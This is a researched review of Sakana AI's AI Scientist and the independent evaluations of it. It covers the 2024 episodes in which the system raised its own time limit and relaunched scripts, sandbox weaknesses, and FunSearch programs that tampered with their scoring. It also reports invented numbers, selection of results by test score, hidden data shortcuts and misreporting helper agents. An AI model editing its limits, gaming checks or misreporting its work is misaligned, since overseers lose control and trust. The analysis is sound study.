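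The prompt may have contributed to this mistake. An online notebook page, *perform experiments*, reproduces the wording from the released code. The statement that "we will run the command" after each change is followed by "YOUR PROPOSED CHANGE MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". The researchers meant that the edited script must still work when their program starts it with that command. A model could easily respond instead by writing a change that runs the command itself.

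### Where the limit was, and whether the edits worked

In the released code, a separate program called the runner starts the experiment script and stops it when the time is up. The model can edit the script but not the runner, so it can't get more time by changing a number in the script.

The screenshot, however, shows a change to the script, in code that compares the current time with the script's start time. None of the released templates has a limit there. An earlier template may have had one, and if that was the only limit, raising it would have let the experiment run longer. If the runner also enforced a two-hour limit, the experiment would still have stopped at two hours.

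Nobody involved has said which it was. Lu and colleagues write that the system "attempted" to extend the limit, and Sakana AI writes that it "tried" to. Neither they nor Dharna and colleagues report a run that lasted longer than two hours.

No one has published a count of these edits. The 2024 report mentions "some cases", while the announcement and the 2026 account each describe a single one. Neither seems to appear in the released experiment logs. The researchers used four language models, but the three sources don't identify which one made the edits, or whether it made them during the runs that produced the 616 ideas or during earlier development. The number of time-outs is also missing, so even an exact count of edits wouldn't show whether they were a strong tendency or a rare error.

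### Two accounts of the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what running code can reach or change. Programmers often build one from a container, which gives the code its own file system and lets the operator cap its memory and number of processes. These caps work only if the code cannot edit them.

Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that their system had "minimal direct sandboxing". Two years later, Dharna and colleagues described "a controlled sandbox environment" with fixed time limits, and quoted the AI Scientist team as saying it ran the code "within a controlled sandbox".

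Both descriptions could be true if the team ran poorly protected software on machines that were cut off from anything important. But a sandbox with ordinary caps on storage and processes would have stopped the checkpoints long before they reached a terabyte, and would have stopped the relaunched scripts before anyone had to intervene. The earlier description is also more credible, because the researchers wrote it soon after the events and admitted a weakness in their own software.

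The researchers recommended strict sandboxing, with containers, a limit on storage and no internet access except to the Semantic Scholar database. Restricting internet access also makes the program less likely to install a malicious library, since libraries are code written by other people. In *AI Scientist 実際に動かした中身の解説*, a Japanese user's guide to running the released code, the writer also warns that the AI keeps installing new libraries during experiments and advises using a container.

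Moving the time limit to the runner prevents the edits but not necessarily the relaunching. If the runner stops only the process it started, copies launched by that process can keep running past the limit. Shutting down the whole container when time runs out is safer.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying a stated objective or constraint in a way its designer did not intend. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a computer game in which players explore a dungeon. Researchers trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down, and it succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than they expected. The agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the program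 that checked for success counted this as finding her.

A closer parallel comes from FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and a second program runs and scores them. Alex Novikov, one of the FunSearch researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that some of the model's programs interfered with the scoring. One found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make the problem easier. He thinks this kind of cheating is particularly likely when researchers test a language model's code by running it, because there are so many ways for the code to tamper with the environment it runs in.

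In both examples, selection favoured the cheats. Training made the NetHack agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and FunSearch kept the programs with high scores and built on them. The AI Scientist had no comparable process. In the reported experiments, its runs did not change the language model's weights or carry anything over from one project to the next. If the model had a tendency to raise time limits, it must have come from earlier training, perhaps from the many human programmers who do the same.

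### Debugging, gaming or resistance

There are three ways to read the time-limit edits. The model may have been doing ordinary debugging, in which case it saw an error message about a time-out and made an obvious repair. It may have been gaming its instructions by getting the experiment to finish in a way it could tell the researchers didn't want. Or the edits may be an early sign of resistance to limits, meaning that the model acts against restrictions as such. The three readings predict different behaviour:

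| Situation | Debugging | Specification gaming | Resistance to limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt explains that the limit is fixed | The model shortens the experiment | It looks for another loophole, such as relaunching the script | It keeps trying to remove the limit |
| The experiment finishes well within the limit | It leaves the limit alone | It leaves the limit alone | It may weaken the limit anyway |
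| The model describes its change | Openly | Openly or not, depending on what earns a good result | It hides the change if it expects people to object |

The known facts best fit the explanation that the model was debugging. It edited the limit after receiving a message that time had run out, and its job at that stage was to repair such errors. It explained the change openly. The released prompt sets a maximum number of runs but no time limit, and nothing in it marks the limit as different from the rest of the code. The same habit of fixing obstacles also led the model to create the missing results folder in the grokking runs.

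Whether the edits also count as specification gaming depends on what the specification includes. The researchers wanted experiments that fit into two hours, and doubling the limit defeats that purpose, so in this sense the term applies. But in the NetHack and FunSearch examples, the system falsely met a clear measure of success. An experiment that runs for four hours can still produce a genuine result, so the edit is closer to exceeding a time limit than to faking an answer. Sakana AI's statement that the system was trying "to increase its chance of success" also suggests gaming, but this is the company's interpretation, and it published no test of it.

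There is little evidence that the system was resisting its limits. None of the accounts mentions an attempt to hide a change or to undo a limit that the model had been told to respect. The other incidents do not look like attempts to gain resources either. The relaunched script eventually crashed, according to the team's 2026 account, and the checkpoints gave the system no advantage. A network with 10 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes, so saving it 25,000 times fills a terabyte. People who study how a network changes during training save many checkpoints, and several of the system's ideas about grokking called for that kind of measurement. Saving a checkpoint after every update was probably a careless way to collect the data.

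An experiment could separate the three readings. Researchers would take a project at the point where the time-out message arrives and generate the model's next reply several hundred times. Some replies would use the original prompt, some a prompt explaining that the limit is fixed and protects other people's work on the same machine, and some a prompt that lets the model ask for more time. A dummy limit in the script would record any tampering, while the real limit stayed in the runner. The researchers would count how often the model shortened the experiment, changed the limit or asked for more time, and check whether its notes mentioned the change. They would also need a control group of experiments that finish in a few minutes, where only the resistance reading predicts tampering. Most of this requires only replies from the language model, not new training runs. To learn whether blocked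 models look for other loopholes, the researchers would have to let some of the projects continue.

Even if debugging is the right explanation, the limits still didn't work. A runaway process uses up a shared computer's resources just as quickly when the model has only misread its instructions.

### Public accounts of the incidents

The AI edited the experiment script, which it had been told to edit, and not the program that controlled the AI. The new instances it started were copies of that script, which ran a small training experiment. The language model did not copy itself, and in these runs it had no access to its own weights. Some commentators in August 2024 therefore went beyond the evidence when they said that the AI had rewritten its own code to escape restrictions and had created new instances of itself.

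The developers at Sakana AI invited the misunderstanding by writing that the system had modified "its own execution script" and "its own code", which sounds like a change to The AI Scientist itself. Dharna and colleagues title their account "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints", although they report nothing that left the machines running the experiments.

They are more careful about a well-known story from 2023, in which GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers testing the model had supplied the TaskRabbit account, suggested hiring someone and operated the browser, though press reports made it sound as though the model had decided to hire a human on its own. The model did come up with the lie that it had a vision impairment. The AI Scientist story is also less striking once the set-up is known, but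 nobody had suggested that the model extend the time limit.

### Later versions and the cases of 2026

The 2025 version, described in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*, writes its own starting code, so the model would have written any limit stored in that code and could freely change it. A limit meant to bind the model has to be set outside the code it writes. The instructions released with the 2025 code tell users to run it in a controlled sandbox, such as a container, which leaves them responsible for the most important protection.

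The AI Scientist team told Dharna and colleagues that attempts like those of 2024 are easy to spot and patch at current levels of ability, but that a more devious agent might be harder to oversee. More serious cases were known by the time *AI Finds A Way* appeared. In the summer of 2026, large AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. As in 2024, the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and the barriers around them were weaker than the testers had assumed.

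The differences are larger. The 2026 agents had been assigned hacking tasks, so breaking into computers was close to what they were supposed to do, and they were far more capable than the 2024 models. These agents also crossed a real boundary and affected people outside the tests. The AI Scientist changed a number in a file it had permission to edit, which is known to have wasted some storage and a researcher's time.

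## 2024–2026: What independent evaluators found

The developers of the first AI Scientist scored its papers with their own Automated Reviewer. They also read and criticised the ten papers they published, but Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues noted in *CODESCIENTIST* (2025) that the system had received no formal human evaluation. From early 2025, outside researchers ran the software, looked for the sources of its ideas and tested how it handled data.

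### A test on recommender systems

In February 2025, Joeran Beel and Moritz Baumgart of the University of Siegen and Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They believed it was the first thorough independent test of the system.

The evaluators chose to study how to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. The developers had not prepared this subject. The evaluators had expected to start with just a prompt, but they had to write a template first. Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, set up the software and did the coding. His template trains FunkSVD, a simple algorithm that describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The data came from MovieLens-100k, a standard collection of film ratings, and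 the language model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The evaluators also had to supply example ideas. One was to adapt the learning rate during training, and the other was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel's own group had recently proposed. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k parts and trains the model k times, testing on a different part each time. E-fold cross-validation sets the number of rounds, e, as it runs, to save energy.

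GPT-4o added ten ideas, bringing the total to twelve, and the program's novelty check judged all of them novel. But adaptive learning rates are well known, as is micro-batching, which GPT-4o proposed. Papers on e-fold cross-validation were available under that exact name in Semantic Scholar, the database the program searches. Beel and colleagues attribute these errors to the program's reliance on keyword matching. The check had rejected a few ideas in their earlier trials, however.

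Coding errors prevented five of the twelve ideas from producing a result, and the coding assistant often cycled between faulty versions of the same script. This failure rate was no worse than in the developers' own runs with GPT-4o, where fewer than half of the ideas led to a successful experiment.

In the seven projects that ran, the assistant made the 6,260-character script about 8% longer in the first round and barely changed its length after that. The paper's abstract gives 8% for every round, but its table shows this only for the first. Length is a crude measure of change, since editing one number can make it a different experiment.

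In the e-fold project, the program was supposed to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but it left e at 2 throughout. It also didn't rerun the k-fold baseline, yet it presented e-fold as the better method. Beel and colleagues say this is impossible, because e-fold can only save energy and can't outperform k-fold. Another paper claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

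### Seven papers for $42

The seven finished papers were six to eight pages long and had a median of five references. Only five of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later, and the e-fold paper cited none of the existing work on e-fold. Four papers had missing figures, repeated sections or similar faults, including a conclusion that read "Conclusions Here". Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, despite the developers' instruction to report only observed results.

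The Automated Reviewer rejected all seven papers. It made some fair criticisms, such as that the papers used a single small dataset, which was the evaluators' choice, but it missed the most serious errors. The evaluators also gave it ten papers written by people, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine. Beel and colleagues write that these included four of the accepted papers, and that the one it approved was a paper the conference had turned down. These statements contradict each other, because the second implies that it rejected all five accepted papers.

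The experiment cost $42 in OpenAI fees, or $6 a paper. People spent about 25 hours on it, or 3.5 hours a paper, plus five hours on installation. Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write a comparable paper and an experienced researcher 10 to 20, so they call the system 3 to 11 times faster. They did not time anyone, and they counted a paper with invented numbers as finished work.

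Even so, the system impressed the evaluators. It had produced complete papers that a hurried instructor might accept as a student's, and they compared its work to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". They considered its faults technical hurdles that later systems would probably overcome. For now, however, they thought that such tools had little practical value and that publishers should not accept papers written entirely by AI. Their evidence comes from one template, one dataset and one language model. *SIGIR Forum* published the study that June with the subtitle "Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?"

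### The search for copied ideas

A paper can also repeat an earlier idea in different words, which a keyword search is likely to miss. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for such borrowing in 50 documents written by language models. Ten were the papers that the AI Scientist's developers had published. The other 40 were research proposals from a program by Chenglei Si and colleagues, whose reviewers had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than people's. Si's team had published four of these proposals as examples, and Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

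Each expert received five new proposals on a topic they knew well and chose three to score. The scale ran from 1 for a completely original proposal to 5 for one whose method matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed.

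These authors confirmed the judgement for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The share rises to 36% if it includes six more cases in which nobody could reach the authors. Three of the AI Scientist's ten papers were among the confirmed cases, two with a score of 5 and one with a 4.

One of the three is "DualDiff", which combines two denoising networks using learned weights. The experts matched it to the Switch Diffusion Transformer, which Byeongjun Park and colleagues had published in March 2024. According to Gupta and Pruthi, the mechanism that sets the weights is identical, and an extra term in the training loss closely resembles one in Park's paper. The AI Scientist's literature search had missed that paper.

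To find out why automatic checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When a language model saw both the proposal and its source, it recognised about 89% of the copies. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, much as the AI Scientist does, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. The commercial service Turnitin and the academic search tool OpenScholar caught none of the 36 they were given. Finding the source is therefore the harder part. Because every proposal in the test was a copy, these figures don't measure how often the checkers would wrongly flag an original one.

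### Disputing the 24%

The experts were given the study's hypothesis and instructed to concentrate on strong cases of plagiarism and to doubt that a language model could produce anything new. Gupta and Pruthi admit that this may have biased the scores upwards. Letting the experts choose three proposals out of five may have done the same, if they chose the ones whose sources they recognised. The 24% is therefore not an estimate of how much AI-generated research is copied. Gupta and Pruthi still suspect that the true rate is higher, because the experts had little time to search.

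The second opinion from the original authors provides some protection, and in four cases they lowered the score by two points or more. But researchers may be quick to see their own ideas in someone else's work.

A more serious gap is that nobody scored human-written papers under the same instructions. Human researchers also combine two or three earlier methods and sometimes miss the closest precedent, so without that comparison the study can't show that language models borrow more than people do.

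"Plagiarism" also implies that the idea came from the source. A model trained on the earlier paper may have reproduced its design or arrived at the same one independently, and comparing the two texts can't show which. Either way, the paper is less original than claimed. The three AI Scientist cases are harder to dismiss than the overall percentage because the experts scored all ten papers, which the developers had chosen themselves. Gupta and Pruthi released the scores and explanations, so readers can check each match.

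### Controlled tests of research practice

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested two open-source systems, the template-free AI Scientist of 2025 and Agent Laboratory, for four errors that may not be visible in a finished paper. For the AI Scientist's code they had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer available, with OpenAI's o3-mini.

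They invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. A program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, such as one requiring exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

**Choice of benchmark.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, whose difficulty the researchers had concealed. When the prompt gave the best existing score for each dataset, 47% of the template-free AI Scientist's choices fell in the easiest of five groups. Without those scores, 18% did, which is close to an even spread. The system therefore seems to have preferred datasets with high existing scores. These percentages cover only the plans that named a dataset, 350 and 308 out of 1,000. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time.

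**Data leakage.** The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a valid method should score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. But in four of 20 runs, the template-free AI Scientist reported accuracy between 97% and 100%. It had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this, so a reader would have taken the result for a breakthrough.

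Luo and colleagues tested whether Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist would misuse metrics by choosing the ones that made their results look better. The prompt described two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers added errors to the test labels that lowered one more than the other. Neither system consistently picked the more favourable measure, and the researchers found no sign of deliberate misuse. When one particular measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that one, even if it was the less favourable. In 16 of 40 runs, the template-free AI Scientist reported something other than the two measures, such as the training loss.

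**Selective reporting.** Both systems try several versions of an experiment and choose the most promising. The researchers gave each system sets of five versions and asked it to choose one. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked again. A sound procedure chooses by validation scores and leaves the test data until the end, so its choice should not change. The table shows the percentage of 200 trials in which the systems chose each version.

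| Rank by training and validation scores | Template-free AI Scientist, original test scores | Same, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Same, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0 | 31.5 | 78.5 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 20.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

When the worst version had the best test score, the template-free AI Scientist chose it 49% of the time. Results rarely conflict this sharply in real experiments, so this figure doesn't measure how many of its papers are affected. But it shows that test scores influence the system's choice, so the reported results make the method look better than it is.

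Luo and colleagues then tested whether a Google language model could detect these errors. They gave it 200 projects for each error, half of them faulty. For two of the errors they had to plant faults, because the systems had produced too few. The model judged 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the code and logs. It still flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. The researchers want journals to require code and logs with every AI-generated paper.

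Jansen and colleagues also found that their own system's papers could describe something very different from what its code did. The system reported 19 discoveries. Outside experts reviewed the papers, and the team read the code and tried to repeat the experiments. After these checks, six of the discoveries appeared sound and at least slightly new.

### Faults of the models and faults of the design

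How often the code crashes depends heavily on the language model. In the developers' own diffusion runs, Claude had more than twice as many successful experiments as GPT-4o. The outdated references and the failure to notice an impossible result were probably also due in large part to the weaknesses of 2024 models.

The problem with the selection step is in the program's design. A better language model would not fix it, because the program would still show the model the test scores. The remedy is to withhold the scores until the choice is final. The novelty check has a similar flaw. A stronger model might search better, but the program would still treat a failed search as a sign that the idea is new. Invented numbers are a fault of both the model, which makes them up, and the design, which includes no step to compare the paper with the experiment logs.

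In *Nature*, the system's developers, Lu and colleagues, report that newer language models and more computing both raised the quality of its papers, and they infer that future versions will be much more capable. They again measured quality with the Automated Reviewer, and a reviewer that reads only the paper would be unlikely to detect that the system had selected its results by test score.

Outside comparisons from 2026 also often rely on automated judges. *FARS* (2026), a report on a competing system, gives one automated reviewer's ratings for 71 papers by the first AI Scientist and three by the template-free version. The averages were 2.29 and 2.40 out of 10, and no paper reached the acceptance level of 6. Human experts who reviewed the competing system's papers were markedly stricter than the automated reviewer. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) compares research systems on 60 papers,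 scored only by language models. Such scores can be manipulated, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites tests in which fabricated papers received marks high enough for acceptance. AI reviewers judged the papers of another recent system, and people scored only some of them, according to the survey in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

### Newer models on unpublished questions

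Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent one research question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, without showing it the papers. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent could not have memorised the answers or found them online. Each paper's authors, who knew the subject exceptionally well, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers.

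One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs from the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model fees, additional money for graphics chips and full access to the web.

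The agents did all the engineering without help, except for a bug in OpenClaw that people had to patch. They fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The research was also more honest than the 2024 system's. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence contradicted. Helper agents did misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. The improvement was partly due to design, since the first AI Scientist had no such check.

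The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had been asked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

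A reviewing agent read about fifteen drafts, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The two agents writing the papers responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. Their papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for rejection.

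The team ran the second question again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent program. This agent worked with real data that had changed over time or between settings, which the first agent had hardly done. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to properly test the one it chose. It also produced no new contribution.

Newer models seem to avoid many of the coding failures and false numbers that Beel and colleagues found, but they still seem to choose experiments poorly. The evaluation covered only two questions, which is a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the evaluation. Some of the evaluation's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and they disclose this bias. The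 evaluators also had no human researcher attempt the same questions in six days, whereas the original authors had spent months on them.

The agents did not use the strongest model available. Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its Fable 5 model to do advanced AI research, so the team could not test it properly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

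## 2025: The AI-written paper in ICLR workshop review

In early 2025 the AI Scientist team submitted three papers written by a new version of the system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to such conferences, and they have a lower standard for acceptance. The human reviewers did not know which submissions a machine had written, and one of the three papers scored well enough to be accepted.

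Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the system and the experiment in *The AI Scientist-v2*. FLAIR took part in the work but did not lead it. Yutaro Yamada of Sakana AI wrote the tree search at the centre of the new version, and he and Robert Lange ran the paper generation. Chris Lu, whose only listed affiliation in the paper is FLAIR, helped start the project, and he and Foerster gave advice and feedback.

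### Four stages

The template-free AI Scientist needs only a broad topic. A language model writes a proposal that resembles the abstract of a paper, and it must search the literature at least once before it settles on an idea. The experiments then go through four stages:

1. **Prototype.** The model writes a first working version from nothing. The stage ends when the code runs.
2. **Tuning.** It adjusts settings such as the learning rate. According to the methods section in *Nature*, this stage ends when the training curves have settled and the code has run on at least two datasets. In the supplement to their preprint, Lu and colleagues give a different rule, which is that the code must beat a baseline on measures the model itself has chosen.
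3. **Main experiments.** The model tests the idea until the computing budget runs out. If the runs finish far too quickly, the program suggests harder experiments.
4. **Ablations.** It tests which parts of the method matter, again until the budget runs out.

The 2024 system ran its experiments in sequence, each building on the last. The new one grows a tree of attempts in every stage. Each attempt is a node that holds a plan, a script, the results, the figures and the comments on them.

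A language model writes the plan and the script, and the program runs the script. If the script crashes, the program saves the error message and marks the node as buggy. If the script finishes, the program plots the results and a vision model checks the figures. A missing legend or a misleading plot also makes the node buggy. All other nodes count as non-buggy.

The program then picks several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise it picks the most promising non-buggy node to improve, a strategy known as best-first search. A language model judges which node is most promising from its metrics, how its training progressed and the quality of its plots. AIDE, the coding agent that inspired this design, instead ranks nodes by a single number such as validation accuracy.

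At the end of a stage, a language model chooses the best node as the root of the next tree. The program also repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds, so the paper can report means and standard deviations.

Each experiment may run for one hour, half the 2024 limit. The program that launches the scripts checks for time-outs, so this limit is outside the code that the model writes. The settings published in April 2025 allowed up to 21 nodes in the first stage, 12 in each of the other stages, and 15 hours for a whole paper.

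The two labels record whether the code ran and whether the figures were readable. A script that runs without errors but tests the wrong thing is still labeled non-buggy. This weakness affected at least one of the workshop papers.

### A tree from an actual run

Lu and colleagues' *Nature* paper shows one tree, from a project on shortcut learning that was not among the workshop submissions. If most of the 3s in a set of handwritten digits are red and most of the 7s are green, a network can learn the colours and ignore the shapes. The system's idea was to suppress whatever the network learns fastest, because shortcuts are often easy to learn.

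The root node built a coloured version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested whether slowing the learning of certain weights made the network rely less on colour. One later node fixed a crash, made the colour signal sharper and added CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Another balanced the colour and digit combinations so that none was empty, and another adjusted how strongly that learning was slowed.

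Further nodes added the Waterbirds dataset (bird pictures with land or water backgrounds), switched to a pretrained network and fixed an array-handling error. The ablations varied the warm-up length, the penalty's strength and how the penalty adapted during training.

Much of this is repair work and ordinary good practice. People probably also supplied part of the material. The system normally downloads its data from Hugging Face, but CelebA and Waterbirds were exceptions. In such cases, the researchers can store a dataset locally and add instructions to the prompt.

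### Which language models wrote the papers

The methods section in *Nature* lists OpenAI's o3 for ideas and code criticism, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code, GPT-4o for images and o4-mini for reviewing. These can't all be the models used for the workshop papers, because OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May, after the workshop's reviewers had finished.

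The April 2025 report lists earlier models: the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code, GPT-4o for feedback and summaries, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 for writing. These models almost certainly produced the three papers, though neither publication says so directly, and the list doesn't include the model that proposed the ideas. The paper that did well in review is therefore evidence about models from 2024.

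### The experiment

The workshop was called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and collected negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The University of British Columbia's research ethics board approved the study, and the leaders of ICLR and the workshop's organisers agreed to it in advance. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which, and could decline to review them. The 2025 report also states that reviewers heard of the experiment only after the review, though this may refer to the details.

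The system first produced about 20 ideas on core machine-learning topics, then about 20 more after the team changed the prompt to ask for practical applications. The team chose three of these ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best paper for each idea. In choosing, they considered how well the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and did what it should, and whether the formatting was correct. They did not edit the ideas, code, results or text.

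The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. The table gives each paper's reviewer scores out of 10 and the team's own score by workshop standards. The report includes only two reviews of the paper on label noise.

| Subject | Workshop reviewers | AI Scientist team |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 6, 7, 6 | 5 |
| Label noise and calibration | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 |

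Reviewers vary a lot. The one who gave the pest paper a 7 recommended acceptance and found it well structured, although citations were missing. One of the reviewers who gave the successful paper a 6 chose a confidence level indicating that they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

### Why "accepted" is too strong

The successful paper's review scores averaged 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold. Reviewers' scores are only recommendations, which a senior reviewer or organiser normally weighs in a meta-review before the final decision. This paper never got a meta-review because the team had agreed beforehand to withdraw all AI-generated submissions, whatever their scores, to avoid setting a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for such work. The organisers said that the paper would "in all likelihood" have been accepted if it had not been withdrawn.

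The abstract in *Nature* claims only that the paper passed the first round of review, which is accurate. Elsewhere the same article calls it "the accepted manuscript", and the 2025 report lists it as "Accepted". Sakana AI's announcement of the *Nature* article refers to "our accepted AI submissions", though only one of the three had scored high enough for acceptance.

The organisers' estimate is easy to believe, because the paper ranked in the top 45% of submissions (about 19th of 43) and the workshop accepted about 70% (roughly 30 papers).

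### The paper's question and result

*Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization* is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 can also work out 3 × 4, but neural networks often fail at this.

The system trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network whose memory is called the hidden state. The network had to read short sums one symbol at a time and give the answer. The idea was to add a penalty whenever the hidden state changed a lot between symbols:

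L = L_main + λ · (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here L_main is the ordinary prediction error, hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to make the hidden state change more smoothly, so that the network would build its answer up from parts.

The penalty did not improve accuracy as hoped. The network without it scored about 84% on the test sums, with any answer within 0.5 of the true value counted as right. A larger λ reduced the changes between steps, as intended, but sometimes lowered accuracy. Sums with a wider choice of operators were harder with or without the penalty. The original proposal also included plans to test on standard language benchmarks and machine translation, but the paper reports no such tests.

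Reviewers liked the clear account of a failure. They asked why the penalty should help at all, and wanted to see it tested on other kinds of networks and other tasks.

### Errors the reviewers could not see

The team then read the code and found that the penalty acted on the embeddings instead of the hidden state, so the experiments did not test the idea described in the paper. Embeddings are the vectors that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes them. A symbol's embedding is the same wherever it occurs, so the penalty only pushes the vectors for "3", "+" and "4" closer together, which if anything makes the symbols harder to tell apart.

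The training and test data also overlapped, although according to the paper, the network had never seen the 200 test sums during training. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times and estimated the overlap at about 57%.

Their own description of the code suggests that even 57% is too low. Each sum has two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator, so with addition and multiplication there are only 81 × 2 = 162 possible sums. A thousand random training examples would include almost all of them, so about 99.8% of the test examples should be repeats. The 57% may come from counting each repeated sum once, since 200 random draws from 162 sums contain about 115 different ones, which is 57% of 200. If so, the experiment measured how well the network remembered sums it had already seen, and its result is very weak evidence about generalisation.

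The other errors were smaller:

- The text describes an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on particular symbols, as no better than the plain one. The figure shows it reaching 100%. When the team reran both with numbers from 10 to 19, the attention version scored 56% and the plain one 0%.
- One caption reports falling accuracy where the figure shows rising error.
- The paper cites a textbook for the LSTM instead of the 1997 article that introduced it.
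- Several settings in the appendix, including the dropout rates and values of λ, differ from those in the code.

The team still called the paper "technically sound" and a borderline accept for the workshop, though below the standard of the main conference. That seems generous given the first two errors. The reviewers had only the finished paper, and one summarised the method as the paper does, as a penalty on the hidden state.

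### The two rejected papers

The second paper examined how wrong labels in the training data affect a network's calibration, which is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard correction, helped only a little. The system had written code for it but never used it. Yamada and colleagues think the model writing the paper saw the plan and the code and assumed the experiment had been run. Some citations appeared as question marks, and one reviewer thought the paper was an unfinished draft.

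The third paper was on recognising crop pests in photographs. People had to download the data by hand, and they cut it to a tenth of its size to save time. The paper reports the full 25,126 images, although the system used about 2,500.

This project also shows how a search that favours code that runs can drift from its plan. The system tried to train one network on several datasets together, with an extra component to help it adapt between them, but that version crashed. The system went on with a simpler version that ran but no longer tested the plan, because it trained a separate network on each dataset. The paper still calls this "multi-dataset training".

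### How much the result proves

The workshop accepted about 70% of papers, while ICLR's main conference accepted 32% that year. The theme also helped, because the workshop invited papers on methods that bring no improvement, which are hard to publish at most venues.

One success in three is below the human rate, but three papers are too few for a comparison. If each had an independent 70% chance, at most one would succeed about 22% of the time. People had also selected these three papers from the system's output, so they were not typical of it.

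Yamada and colleagues compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They argue that the selected papers would have existed without it, along with many others, and that they only wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review. The argument holds for that narrow claim, but it doesn't establish how often the system succeeds, and the team has not published the number of complete papers it discarded.

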